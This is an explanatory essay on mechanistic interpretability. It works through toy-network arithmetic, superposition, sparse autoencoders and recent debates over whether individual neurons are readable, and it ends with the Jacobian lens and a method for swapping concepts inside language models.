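# Can designers inspect and change the high-level structure of a trained neural network?

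## What designers set directly and what training forms

A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units, joined by connections of adjustable strength. Designers choose how the units connect, gather examples, and run a training procedure that adjusts the strengths until the outputs are close to the ones they want. They do not write the network's behaviour line by line. Chatbots, image recognisers and programs that predict the shapes of proteins are all made this way. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

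A developer can print every number in a network at any moment of its operation and overwrite any of them, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to find out. Its progress determines how far designers can find, read and change the concepts and procedures that training leaves behind.

### From numbers to a next word

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. For example, a toy model, far smaller than any in use, might be given the text "The kettle has boiled, so the water is". To keep the arithmetic short, its only possible next words are "hot" and "cold".

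Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each position in the text. The list has thousands of entries in a large model and two in the toy. At the last word, "is", it starts as (0.5, 0.2), which stands for the word itself. Layers, which are groups of units, then work one after another, each taking the list as input and adding something to it. The toy's first layer is an attention layer, which brings in information from other positions. It uses information from "kettle" and "boiled" to add (1, 0.3), so the list becomes (1.5, 0.5).

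The second layer has one neuron. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. This one has the weights 1 and −1, so its sum is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Its function keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the result is 1. That result is multiplied by two outgoing weights of 0.5, which adds (0.5, 0.5) to the residual stream and brings it to (2, 1).

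The toy picks a word by scoring both candidates, using two more weights for each. "Hot" has the weights (0.5, 1) and scores 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. "Cold" has (1, −0.5) and scores 1.5. A standard formula, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, turns these scores into probabilities of 62 per cent for "hot" and 38 per cent for "cold".

The weights are the same for every text. The neuron's 1 and the stream's (2, 1) are activations, which the model computes for this one text and then discards. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, compared the weights to the program in a conventional computer. In that comparison, the activations are the values the program holds while it runs.

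The weights themselves come from training. Designers start with small random ones and feed in text whose next word they already have. Suppose the next word really is "hot". The usual measure of error for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right word, here −ln 0.62, or about 0.47; a model that was certain and right would have an error of zero. For each weight *w*, the procedure then computes how fast the error *E* would change if that weight rose a little. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, gave the simplest rule for what to do next:

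Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and ε sets the size of the step. For the first of the two "hot" weights, the derivative of the error is (0.62 − 1) × 2, or about −0.76. With ε = 0.1, the weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.58, and that change alone raises the probability of "hot" from 62 to 66 per cent. Back-propagation, the method in the paper's title, finds the derivatives for every earlier layer by working backwards from the output with the chain rule of calculus. This procedure is called gradient descent, and training a large model repeats it over billions of weights and trillions of words.

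### Three levels

The rule for that training step contains an error, a derivative and a step size, but no term for heat. If the model develops anything like a concept of temperature, it does so because that concept lowers the error on many sentences.

It helps to distinguish three levels. Designers directly set the first, which consists of the architecture, the data and the training signal (the measure of error or reward). The second is the low-level numbers, the weights and activations, all of which designers can inspect and change. The third is the high-level structure, which consists of the concepts, plans and procedures that the network uses across many inputs, each spread across many weights. No file lists these. An example would be a single concept of temperature that the network applies to kettles, deserts and fevers.

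Designers can influence this structure through the training data or the weights, but both methods are clumsy. They can add ten thousand sentences about scalds to the data, retrain the model, and hope it becomes more careful about hot water. They can also set a weight precisely, for example by changing it from 0.5 to 0.9, but they do not know what the change means.

The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* compares learning to a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's readable source code into machine instructions. In training, the source is data, and the resulting program is in a language nobody reads. The comparison works for access, since people do patch compiled programs without the source. But it overstates how well people understand training. Engineers know what a compiler does with each construct in the source, and nobody has an equivalent account of gradient descent.

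### The argument of the 1980s

In the earliest learning networks, designers mostly set the middle level themselves. The best-known kind, the perceptron, combined the outputs of a fixed set of hand-built or random feature detectors, and training adjusted only the weights on those outputs. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied the limits of such machines. They distrusted the popular idea that what a machine learned was spread throughout its network, and suspected that when a machine succeeded, some small part of the network was responsible. They also held that learning much at a useful speed requires a lot of structure beforehand.

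Back-propagation let training shape a network's hidden units, whose values neither the input nor the desired output specifies. Rumelhart and colleagues gave an example small enough that the network's whole procedure can be read directly from its weights. The network had two hidden units and had to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its centre. After 1,425 passes through all 64 patterns, each hidden unit had equal and opposite weights on mirror-image inputs, so a symmetrical pattern summed to zero and left both units off. The weights on each side of the centre were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no asymmetrical pattern could sum to zero.

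The more famous case concerned concepts. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, built a network to complete facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same shape and twelve people in each. Given "Colin" and "has aunt", it should produce Jennifer and Margaret. Every person had a separate input unit, so the input gave no hint that any two people were alike. The signal then had to squeeze through six hidden units. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts and looked at the weights into those six:

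- Unit 1 separated the English from the Italians, and most of the other units ignored that difference.
- Unit 2 tracked generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate level of activity.
- Unit 6 tracked the branch of the family.

Hinton had put none of these features into the data. When tested on four facts held back from training, the network got all four right in one run and three in another, which suggests the features helped it answer.

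None of the six units encoded a person's sex, although that seems an obvious thing to record about a relative. Hinton thought this was probably because each relationship word, such as "aunt", already fixes the sex of the answer, which makes the first person's sex redundant. Training produces features that reduce the error, and these need not be the ones an observer would expect.

Hinton's network was also easier to interpret than a large language model. It had only six units to inspect, rather than millions, and each incoming weight came from a named person. Hinton also shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each update, so a weight stayed large only if it helped reduce the network's errors. Even so, the evidence was limited to the pattern of weights and four held-out facts. Hinton did not alter unit 2 to see whether the network's answers shifted to a different generation.

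Smolensky doubted that readings of this kind could ever be complete. On Smolensky's hypothesis, a concept in such a network is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. (Hinton's network fits this only partly, because generation had its own unit, while each person was a pattern over all six.) Smolensky inferred that a complete and precise account generally exists only at the level of the units, and that any account in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate. Smolensky offered this hypothesis to organise research and did not argue for its truth. If it is right, designers will have to work with approximations, and how good these must be will depend on the change they want to make.

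Minsky and Papert returned to the subject in an epilogue to the 1988 edition of their book. *Reading Made-Up Minds* traces to that epilogue a version of the lasting complaint that a network's weights look like meaningless numbers, so training appears to be the only way to program it. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) added that making a trained network do something new would generally require changing all its weights, whereas an ordinary computer is usually much easier to repurpose. He also reprinted a passage on parallel processing from the epilogue, in which he and Papert argued that distributed representations active in the same network must interact, and only sometimes do so usefully. Their argument suggests that altering one concept could have unwanted effects on neighbouring ones.

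The complaint combines two claims. The first is that nobody can write a useful set of weights by hand. *Reading Made-Up Minds* concedes this, and it looks right for anything the size of a language model. The second is that nobody can understand or adjust the weights after training. Hinton's six units were already evidence against the strong form of that claim, at least for a tiny network. Minsky's corollary is the more useful version because it predicts that small, targeted edits to a trained network should mostly fail.

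### Reading a concept, and testing the reading

Matching each concept in a language model to a single neuron is difficult. Sharkey and colleagues point to neurons that respond to several kinds of input. A network can also store more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations, an arrangement called superposition. Researchers therefore often look for a concept direction, which is a direction along which the strength of activation tracks one concept.

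In the toy model, suppose a researcher compares activations on sentences about hot things with activations on sentences about cold things, and arrives at the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). Its length is 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. To read the concept from the activation h = (2, 1), the researcher multiplies matching entries and adds:

h·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

Designers can also use the same direction to change the activation. Adding 3v, which is (1.8, 2.4), moves the activation to (3.8, 3.4) and raises the reading by exactly 3, to 5. Subtracting 2v instead gives (0.8, −0.6) and a reading of zero, which removes the concept as far as this direction measures it. Researchers call such changes steering when they make them while the network runs, without changing the weights.

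A high reading on its own shows only a correlation. If most of the hot things in the researcher's sentences were in kitchens, v may track kitchens instead of heat. A sentence about a freezing kitchen would reveal this, and the researcher could fix it by choosing better sentences. But better sentences can't help if the number tracks heat perfectly and the rest of the network doesn't use it. Sharkey and colleagues raise the same problem for probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to detect a concept in activations. They point out that a probe picks up a correlation, which may or may not cause anything.

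We can see how this can happen in the toy network by keeping everything up to the activation (2, 1) the same and comparing the original output weights with another set that training might have reached.

| Weights for "hot" and "cold" | Reading, before and after adding 3v | Probability of "hot", before and after |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) and (1, −0.5) | 2, then 5 | 62%, then 96% |
| (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.6) | 2, then 5 | 73%, then 73% |

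The two networks give identical readings, however many are taken, but an intervention (a deliberate change to activations or weights) distinguishes them immediately. In the second network, adding 3v raises both scores by 1.8, so the choice of word does not change.

A large intervention can push a network's activations to values that no real text produces, and the network's response to those values may reveal little about how it normally works. An explanation is faithful only if it matches the computation the network actually performs, and one successful intervention isn't enough to show that.

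### Five tests of an edit

Suppose a designer edits a full-sized model so that it says kettles chill water. One changed sentence would be a good demonstration but weak evidence that the edit worked. Five tests give a fuller picture, and an edit can pass some and fail others, so success is a matter of degree.

- It works. The model now completes the kettle sentence with "cold".
- It spares other behaviour. Ovens still heat food, and the model still writes fluent English. Any unintended change is a side effect.
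- It carries over to related cases. Asked how to make tea, the model should stop recommending a kettle, and it should no longer warn that a kettle can scald.
- The designer predicted the effect beforehand. Someone who tries a hundred directions and keeps the one that happened to work has found a useful trick, but has not shown much understanding. Sharkey and colleagues build prediction into their definition of understanding a network, alongside practical aims such as better control.
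- It lasts. The change holds through a long conversation and survives further training. Steering stops as soon as the designer stops adding the direction.

Getting an edit to carry over to the facts it should affect makes it harder to spare the rest, for a reason Hinton gave in 1986. When training changes the weights to store something new about one concept, the change also affects concepts with similar patterns of activity. Hinton counted this as a strength because it lets a network generalise without extra instruction. But the same effect that carries a new fact about kettles over to tea-making may also carry it to boilers and saucepans, and the weights contain no record of where the designer wanted it to stop.

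## Finding the units that carry concepts

Before designers can read or edit a concept, they have to choose which of a network's numbers to look at, and a bad choice can make a readable network seem unreadable. InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, contains a neuron that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A designer who treats this neuron as a cat detector will get false positives from pictures of cars. Setting it to zero to stop the network recognising cats will probably also make the network worse at recognising cars.

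Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues made this neuron famous in 2020 as an example of polysemanticity, where one neuron has several apparently unrelated meanings. If most neurons are polysemantic, cataloguing them is little help in finding concepts. Much of the field took that view for several years and trained separate networks to find better units. In 2026 several groups re-examined neurons and found them much easier to interpret than earlier work had suggested.

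### Three concepts in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog essay for lay readers, explains why this would help the network. With one concept per neuron, 1,000 neurons could hold at most 1,000 concepts, and a network needs several concepts just to recognise a dog.

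Two neurons and three concepts are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the neurons take negative as well as positive values, and let the concepts be tea, chess and law, with directions of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart:

- tea: (1, 0)
- chess: (−0.5, 0.87)
- law: (−0.5, −0.87)

A text about tea sets the two neurons to (1, 0). Reading each concept the same way as heat in the kettle example gives 1 for tea and −0.5 each for chess and law. The two negative readings are interference, since the text has nothing to do with either subject. A threshold at zero, like the toy neuron's, removes them.

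| Concepts in the text | The two neurons | Readings for tea, chess, law | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Tea and chess | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two of the three concepts are present, each reads at half strength, and when all three are present, their directions cancel and the layer records none of them. So the scheme works only if the concepts rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1 per cent of texts, only about 1 per cent of the texts that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears independently in half of all texts, then half of all texts contain more than one, and the network would do better to store fewer concepts.

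Packing concepts more tightly makes the interference worse. In an Astral Codex Ten example with five concepts in two neurons, "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". If the five directions are evenly spaced and two concepts with one other between them are both active, each of the two reads 0.19, while the absent concept between them reads 0.62. Real layers have thousands of neurons, though, which leaves room for a very large number of directions that barely overlap.

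A researcher studying one neuron at a time would see that the second neuron is at 0 for tea, 0.87 for chess and −0.87 for law, which looks like an arbitrary mixture. Yet anyone who knows the directions can easily read all three concepts. If large networks work this way, the researcher's main job is to find those directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Researchers can use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to look for the directions without first listing the concepts. They run a language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer. They train the autoencoder to rewrite each recorded activation *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. The language model's weights stay fixed.

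The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns *x* into a list of strengths *f*, with one entry for each direction in the dictionary:

f = g(W(x − b) + c)

Here *W* is a grid of weights, *b* and *c* are adjustable offsets, and *g* is usually the threshold at zero. The list *f* is normally much longer than *x*. The decoder then multiplies each strength by its direction *d* and adds up the results to get a reconstruction:

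x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training adjusts all of these numbers by gradient descent to lower a loss with two parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. Researchers usually fix each direction's length at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

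The tea example shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the dictionary already holds the right three directions, the offsets are zero, and the activation is (2, 0), which is tea at strength 2. The strengths (2, 0, 0) reconstruct it exactly, but so do (3, 1, 1) and infinitely many other combinations, because the three directions add up to zero. Reconstruction alone gives no reason to prefer the combination that uses only tea. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for (2, 0, 0) and 0.5 for (3, 1, 1), so training favours the simpler combination.

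The penalty also distorts the answer slightly. The loss in this example is lowest when tea has a strength of 1.95, because lowering the strength to that value reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. A top-k rule avoids this distortion because it needs no penalty. It keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the others to zero, but the researcher has to decide in advance how many directions each activation may use.

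The directions have no labels when training ends. To label one, researchers collect the passages where its strength is highest, and a person or a language model describes what those passages have in common. A more careful procedure also tests whether someone can predict the direction's strength on new text from the description alone. Without that test, a label may fit the strongest passages but not describe what the direction does in other text.

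Anthropic (2023) concluded that a neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding and tried the method on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. In 2024 it scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million directions for the model's middle layer. Some directions responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Some responded both to concrete cases of a concept and to abstract discussion of it. Anthropic could also change the model's output by changing a direction's strength, most famously the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

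### Doubts about the dictionaries

These results established that the dictionaries contain many directions that people can interpret and that have some effect on the model, but not that a dictionary lists the parts the model computes with.

A control experiment gave one reason for doubt. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers, whose weights were still random, and the usual overall scores for interpretability were similar to those for trained models. This can happen because a random network still produces similar activations each time it gets the word "kettle", so an autoencoder can find a kettle direction even though the network makes no use of it. The researchers accepted that some directions in trained models clearly come from learned computation, but they argued that you often can't tell from a good average score whether a particular dictionary has found them.

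Dictionaries of different sizes also give different lists of concepts for the same network. A small dictionary might have one entry for dogs, while a larger one has separate entries for spaniels and terriers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this splitting as a drawback of learned dictionaries, along with absorption, in which a specific entry replaces a general one in some of the cases the general entry should cover.

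The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose a model represents a spaniel as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for dogs and one for spaniels. If an autoencoder uses both directions, its penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. If it learns a single direction along their sum, the penalty is proportional to √2, or about 1.41, and it reconstructs the activation just as well. The lower-penalty dictionary therefore has a "dog" entry that stays at zero for spaniels. Someone who relied on that entry to detect dogs would miss every spaniel without warning.

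Some related concepts form a shape in the space of activations, which a list of separate directions does not capture. *The world inside neural networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, collects examples. The days of the week and the months of the year lie on loops, and the years of history lie along a smooth curve. A dictionary could represent the days with seven entries, but those entries would not show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, or that Monday follows Sunday.

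Practical results were disappointing too. Google DeepMind reported negative results on practical tasks in 2025, and Arora and colleagues point to work in which methods trained on labelled examples often beat sparse autoencoders. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the change in mood from an outsider's perspective. It reports that a direction that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, and that attempts at jobs such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. The comparison is a little unfair, since a method trained on labelled examples works only for someone who already has the concept in mind. But most designers who want to make an edit will have one in mind, so they have little reason to train a sparse autoencoder first.

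### Neurons compared with dictionaries

If learned dictionaries have these problems, it matters how much they improved on neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier researchers used the wrong numbers for neurons in this comparison. In the toy model of the kettle sentence, a neuron had an activation of 1 and added (0.5, 0.5) to the residual stream. A real layer has thousands of neurons, and each number it adds to the stream is a sum of contributions from all of them. Earlier comparisons used those sums to represent neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used each neuron's activation before the summing, and needed only about a hundredth as many units to explain a behaviour.

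They suggest this is because a layer applies its simple function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special role in the computation that individual entries of the residual stream don't have.

Arora and colleagues' main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The parents", the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. More complicated versions put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit, a set of connected units that carries out the task. They then tested the circuit on 40 other pairs.

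To choose the neurons, they compared each neuron's activation on the singular and plural sentences. They multiplied the difference by the rate at which the model's preference between the two verbs would change with that neuron, and kept the neurons with the highest scores. They then replaced the activation of every unit outside the circuit with its average over many sentences, which removes any information about the sentence at hand. If *m* is the model's preference for the correct verb, the circuit's faithfulness is:

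(m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing intact)

For example, if the whole model prefers the right verb by 4 points, a model with nothing intact has no preference, and the circuit alone gives a preference of 3.6 points, the faithfulness is 0.9. Arora and colleagues also ran the reverse test, averaging out the circuit and leaving everything else intact. If the preference depends on the circuit, it should then disappear. This test helps catch cases where the circuit can produce the preference but other parts of the model produce it too.

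About 100 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough to control its choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits built from sparse autoencoders were no smaller for the same quality. Because an autoencoder never reconstructs an activation perfectly, Arora and colleagues also allowed the leftover error to count as a unit in these circuits, although nobody can interpret it. Circuits built from neurons have no such error, since they use the network's own activations.

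The tie depends partly on how researchers pick the neurons. With an older scoring method, which averages over ten intermediate steps between the two sentences, autoencoders had a modest lead over neurons. That lead disappeared when Arora and colleagues switched to a method that treats the network as linear around one input. They tested every final circuit in the original model, so this simplification affected only the choice of neurons. The result covers only simple grammar in sentences built from templates.

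Arora and colleagues also tested the model on a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method picked out 257 neurons, and they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. In earlier work, language models had written 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and the one that best predicted the neuron's activations was kept. The 23 neurons formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. In most of 50 similar questions, they could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital by changing a single neuron.

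This is causal evidence that some neurons do what their descriptions say. But changing the group labelled "state" had no effect on the model's top answer, and the researchers had picked the 23 partly because their descriptions made sense. The other 234 may be much harder to interpret. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an online post about the smaller model Gemma-2-2B, describes the same difficulty. In its experiments, small sets of neurons also had large effects, but they often did things like select an answer or suppress generic words, and few matched a clean concept.

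### The case that neurons were readable all along

In October 2026, Cammarata withdrew the interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron that he had helped to make famous. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he says he now thinks it responds to V shapes, such as those in the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen from an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that it responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes reduce its activation.

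These extra cases make the new label convincing, because "cats or cars" gives no reason to expect any of them. The new label is less helpful to someone who wants to edit the network. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars. Setting the neuron to zero would therefore affect both.

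Cammarata also re-examined the circuit that he and Olah first used to introduce superposition, in which a car detector appeared to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons. If the network were storing the car signal there, neurons in later layers should recover it from that combination. Cammarata found none that did, so the best-known example of superposition in a real network may not be one. He also knows of no other published circuit with the expected structure.

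Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer had been the field's standard example of a layer that was hard to understand, with almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. He kept the size and training data the same and added later architectural improvements that other engineers had designed to help deep layers learn. He found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks represented broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars where a large one has many for particular kinds of car. The superposition account suggests that a smaller network should instead mix more unrelated concepts in each neuron, because it has less room.

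Cammarata's best-known figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and he counts the two signs, or poles, separately. In the toy example above, the second neuron would have one pole for chess and one for law. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

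He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gains new meanings during training that develop from its earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some scrambled web addresses and some Bengali text. Once decoded, the addresses contained "pr" words.

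If a network groups unrelated concepts because they rarely occur together, as in superposition, a designer learns almost nothing from the grouping, and an edit could have side effects anywhere. If it groups concepts because they are related, as in recursive generalisation, the side effects should fall mostly on related concepts, where the designer can look for them.

### How much the 90 per cent means

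Cammarata warns against taking the figure too precisely, because it depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a strict judge could call those separate meanings. When he looked more closely at small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97 per cent of the neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures. He says he once removed the headline number but restored it because early readers felt lost without one.

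The 90 per cent is not directly comparable with the 1.7 per cent that Cammarata's project at OpenAI judged interpretable in 2023 because, as thezvi points out, the figures come from different models judged with different tools. Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison, which uses the same network both times. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7 per cent, and now estimates that about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning. Since the network had not changed, the rise must come from better tools, a looser standard of judgement, or both. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is the standard of judgement.

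Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that he finds several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic and does not consider the work a significant update to the big picture. Hindustan Times reports another objection from him that would hold even if every label were right. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a dangerous plan only when it is active together with a neuron for socks. A complete list of what each neuron means on its own would not include that plan.

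Researchers can avoid arguments about the word "concept" by testing how well a description predicts a neuron's behaviour. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in November on another Qwen model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Cammarata is a co-author). Given only a neuron's description, a second language model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since most random text is about something else entirely. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and put in activations that a model had guessed from the description alone. For strong activations, this undid 73 per cent of the damage that their method could have undone. They could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

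Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but most of the neurons they studied had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest. The strongest activations were the easiest to describe and the most important to the model. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations to zero on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. That average could hide a larger effect on rare behaviours that depend on the weak activations.

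The Qwen result also came from one model of an unusually favourable kind, a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in error for 23 open models, most of them without separate experts. The largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5 per cent of its neurons active for each token, nearly three times the share in the Qwen experiment. The smallest had to keep 37.9 per cent, so the share falls as models grow, but the largest still needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Larger models may well have narrower and more readable neurons, as Cammarata argues, but anyone following a whole computation will have far more of them to read.

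### What a neuron adds

Most of this work examines what activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, also examines what each neuron does once active. A neuron affects the rest of the network by adding a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, just as the toy neuron always added some multiple of (0.5, 0.5). Whatever inputs activate it, it can only push the stream in one direction or the opposite direction.

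Much apparent polysemanticity may come from describing neurons by their inputs and ignoring their outputs. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for questions about the Gospel of John. Its inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". The neuron's automatic description, which was based on the inputs that activated it, does not mention John.

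In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs between layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This matters for anyone building a catalogue, because earlier work had suggested that the network's representation of a concept shifts from layer to layer, which could have made a label valid in only one layer.

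In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons, which they selected without labelled examples, did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the task. Sparse autoencoders had given roughly similar results, but using neurons requires no extra training.

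Facts were harder to trace to individual neurons than concepts were. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, which fits Smolensky's old expectation that knowledge would be spread over many units. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can read how the model recalls it. Removing the fact is harder. Switching off the "John" neuron to weaken a model's memory of who wrote the Gospel would probably also make it worse at naming the password cracker John the Ripper, and the many other neurons involved could still supply the Gospel answer.

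## Reading and swapping the concepts a model is reasoning with

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to connect webs to spiders and spiders to eight legs. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. A designer could look for it by reading descriptions of the active neurons, but there are a great many of these and their quality is uneven. A quicker method uses the output weights that every language model has at its end for each word in its vocabulary. These weights can also turn an activation from halfway through the network into a ranked list of words, if someone first translates the activation into the form that the last layer uses.

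### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens, an older tool, skips the translation and applies the output weights directly to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. In the toy model of the kettle sentence, the stream is (1.5, 0.5) after the attention layer. "Hot" then scores 0.5 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.25, and "cold" scores 1 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The logit lens gives a tie, but the model's final output gives "hot" 62 per cent and "cold" 38 per cent. They differ because the logit lens leaves out what the neuron adds later.

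Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, allow for the remaining layers with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt. For each position t, use back-propagation to find how a small change in the stream at layer l would alter the final stream at that position and at every later position t′. These derivatives form a grid of numbers, the Jacobian.
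2. Average the grids over positions and over about 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. This leaves one matrix, Jₗ, for each layer.
3. Multiply an activation hₗ by that matrix, which estimates what the activation would contribute to the final stream in a typical text.
4. Rescale the result, multiply it by W, the output weights of the whole vocabulary, and read off the words with the highest scores.

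If z is the final stream, the two formulas are:

Jₗ = average of ∂z(t′)/∂hₗ(t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

Softmax is the formula that turned scores into probabilities in the kettle example, and norm is the rescaling a model normally applies before its output weights. If Jₗ is a matrix that changes nothing, the second formula becomes the logit lens.

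Suppose the toy's neuron is active in half of the prompts. When it is active, its layer turns a stream of (a, b) into (1.5a − 0.5b, 0.5a + 0.5b). Otherwise, the layer leaves (a, b) unchanged. The average matrix therefore turns (a, b) into (1.25a − 0.25b, 0.25a + 0.75b), which makes the kettle activation (1.75, 0.75). "Hot" then scores 1.625 and "cold" 1.375, so the lens correctly ranks "hot" higher. The margin is half the finished model's because the average includes prompts where the neuron was inactive.

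Averaging loses some accuracy on any one text, but it separates a general readiness to say a word from how one particular text uses it. Counting later positions also matters, because "spider" could well come up after "webs" even though it is not the next word. In an invited response included in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind attributes most of the measured advantage over the logit lens to these later positions.

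On a question that required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour, the Jacobian lens listed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive layers. The logit lens also listed "Mars" and "red", but gave only meaningless fragments in the layers before them. The tuned lens, which uses a matrix trained to match the model's final output, listed "red" from about a third of the way through the model. Of the three, the tuned lens is the best at predicting the next word and the Jacobian lens is the worst, but the Jacobian lens is still a reasonable choice for someone who wants the intermediate steps and can already see the answer.

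### Swapping one concept for another

The lens also gives a concept direction for every word in the vocabulary, without any labelled examples. In the toy model, the direction for "hot" is (0.875, 0.625) and the direction for "cold" is (1.125, −0.625). To swap two concepts, a researcher works out how much of each direction the activation contains, exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of the activation alone. The kettle activation contains 1.2 of "hot" and 0.4 of "cold", so exchanging them gives a new activation of (1.7, −0.5). The neuron then runs as usual, and the model gives 62 per cent to "cold" instead of "hot".

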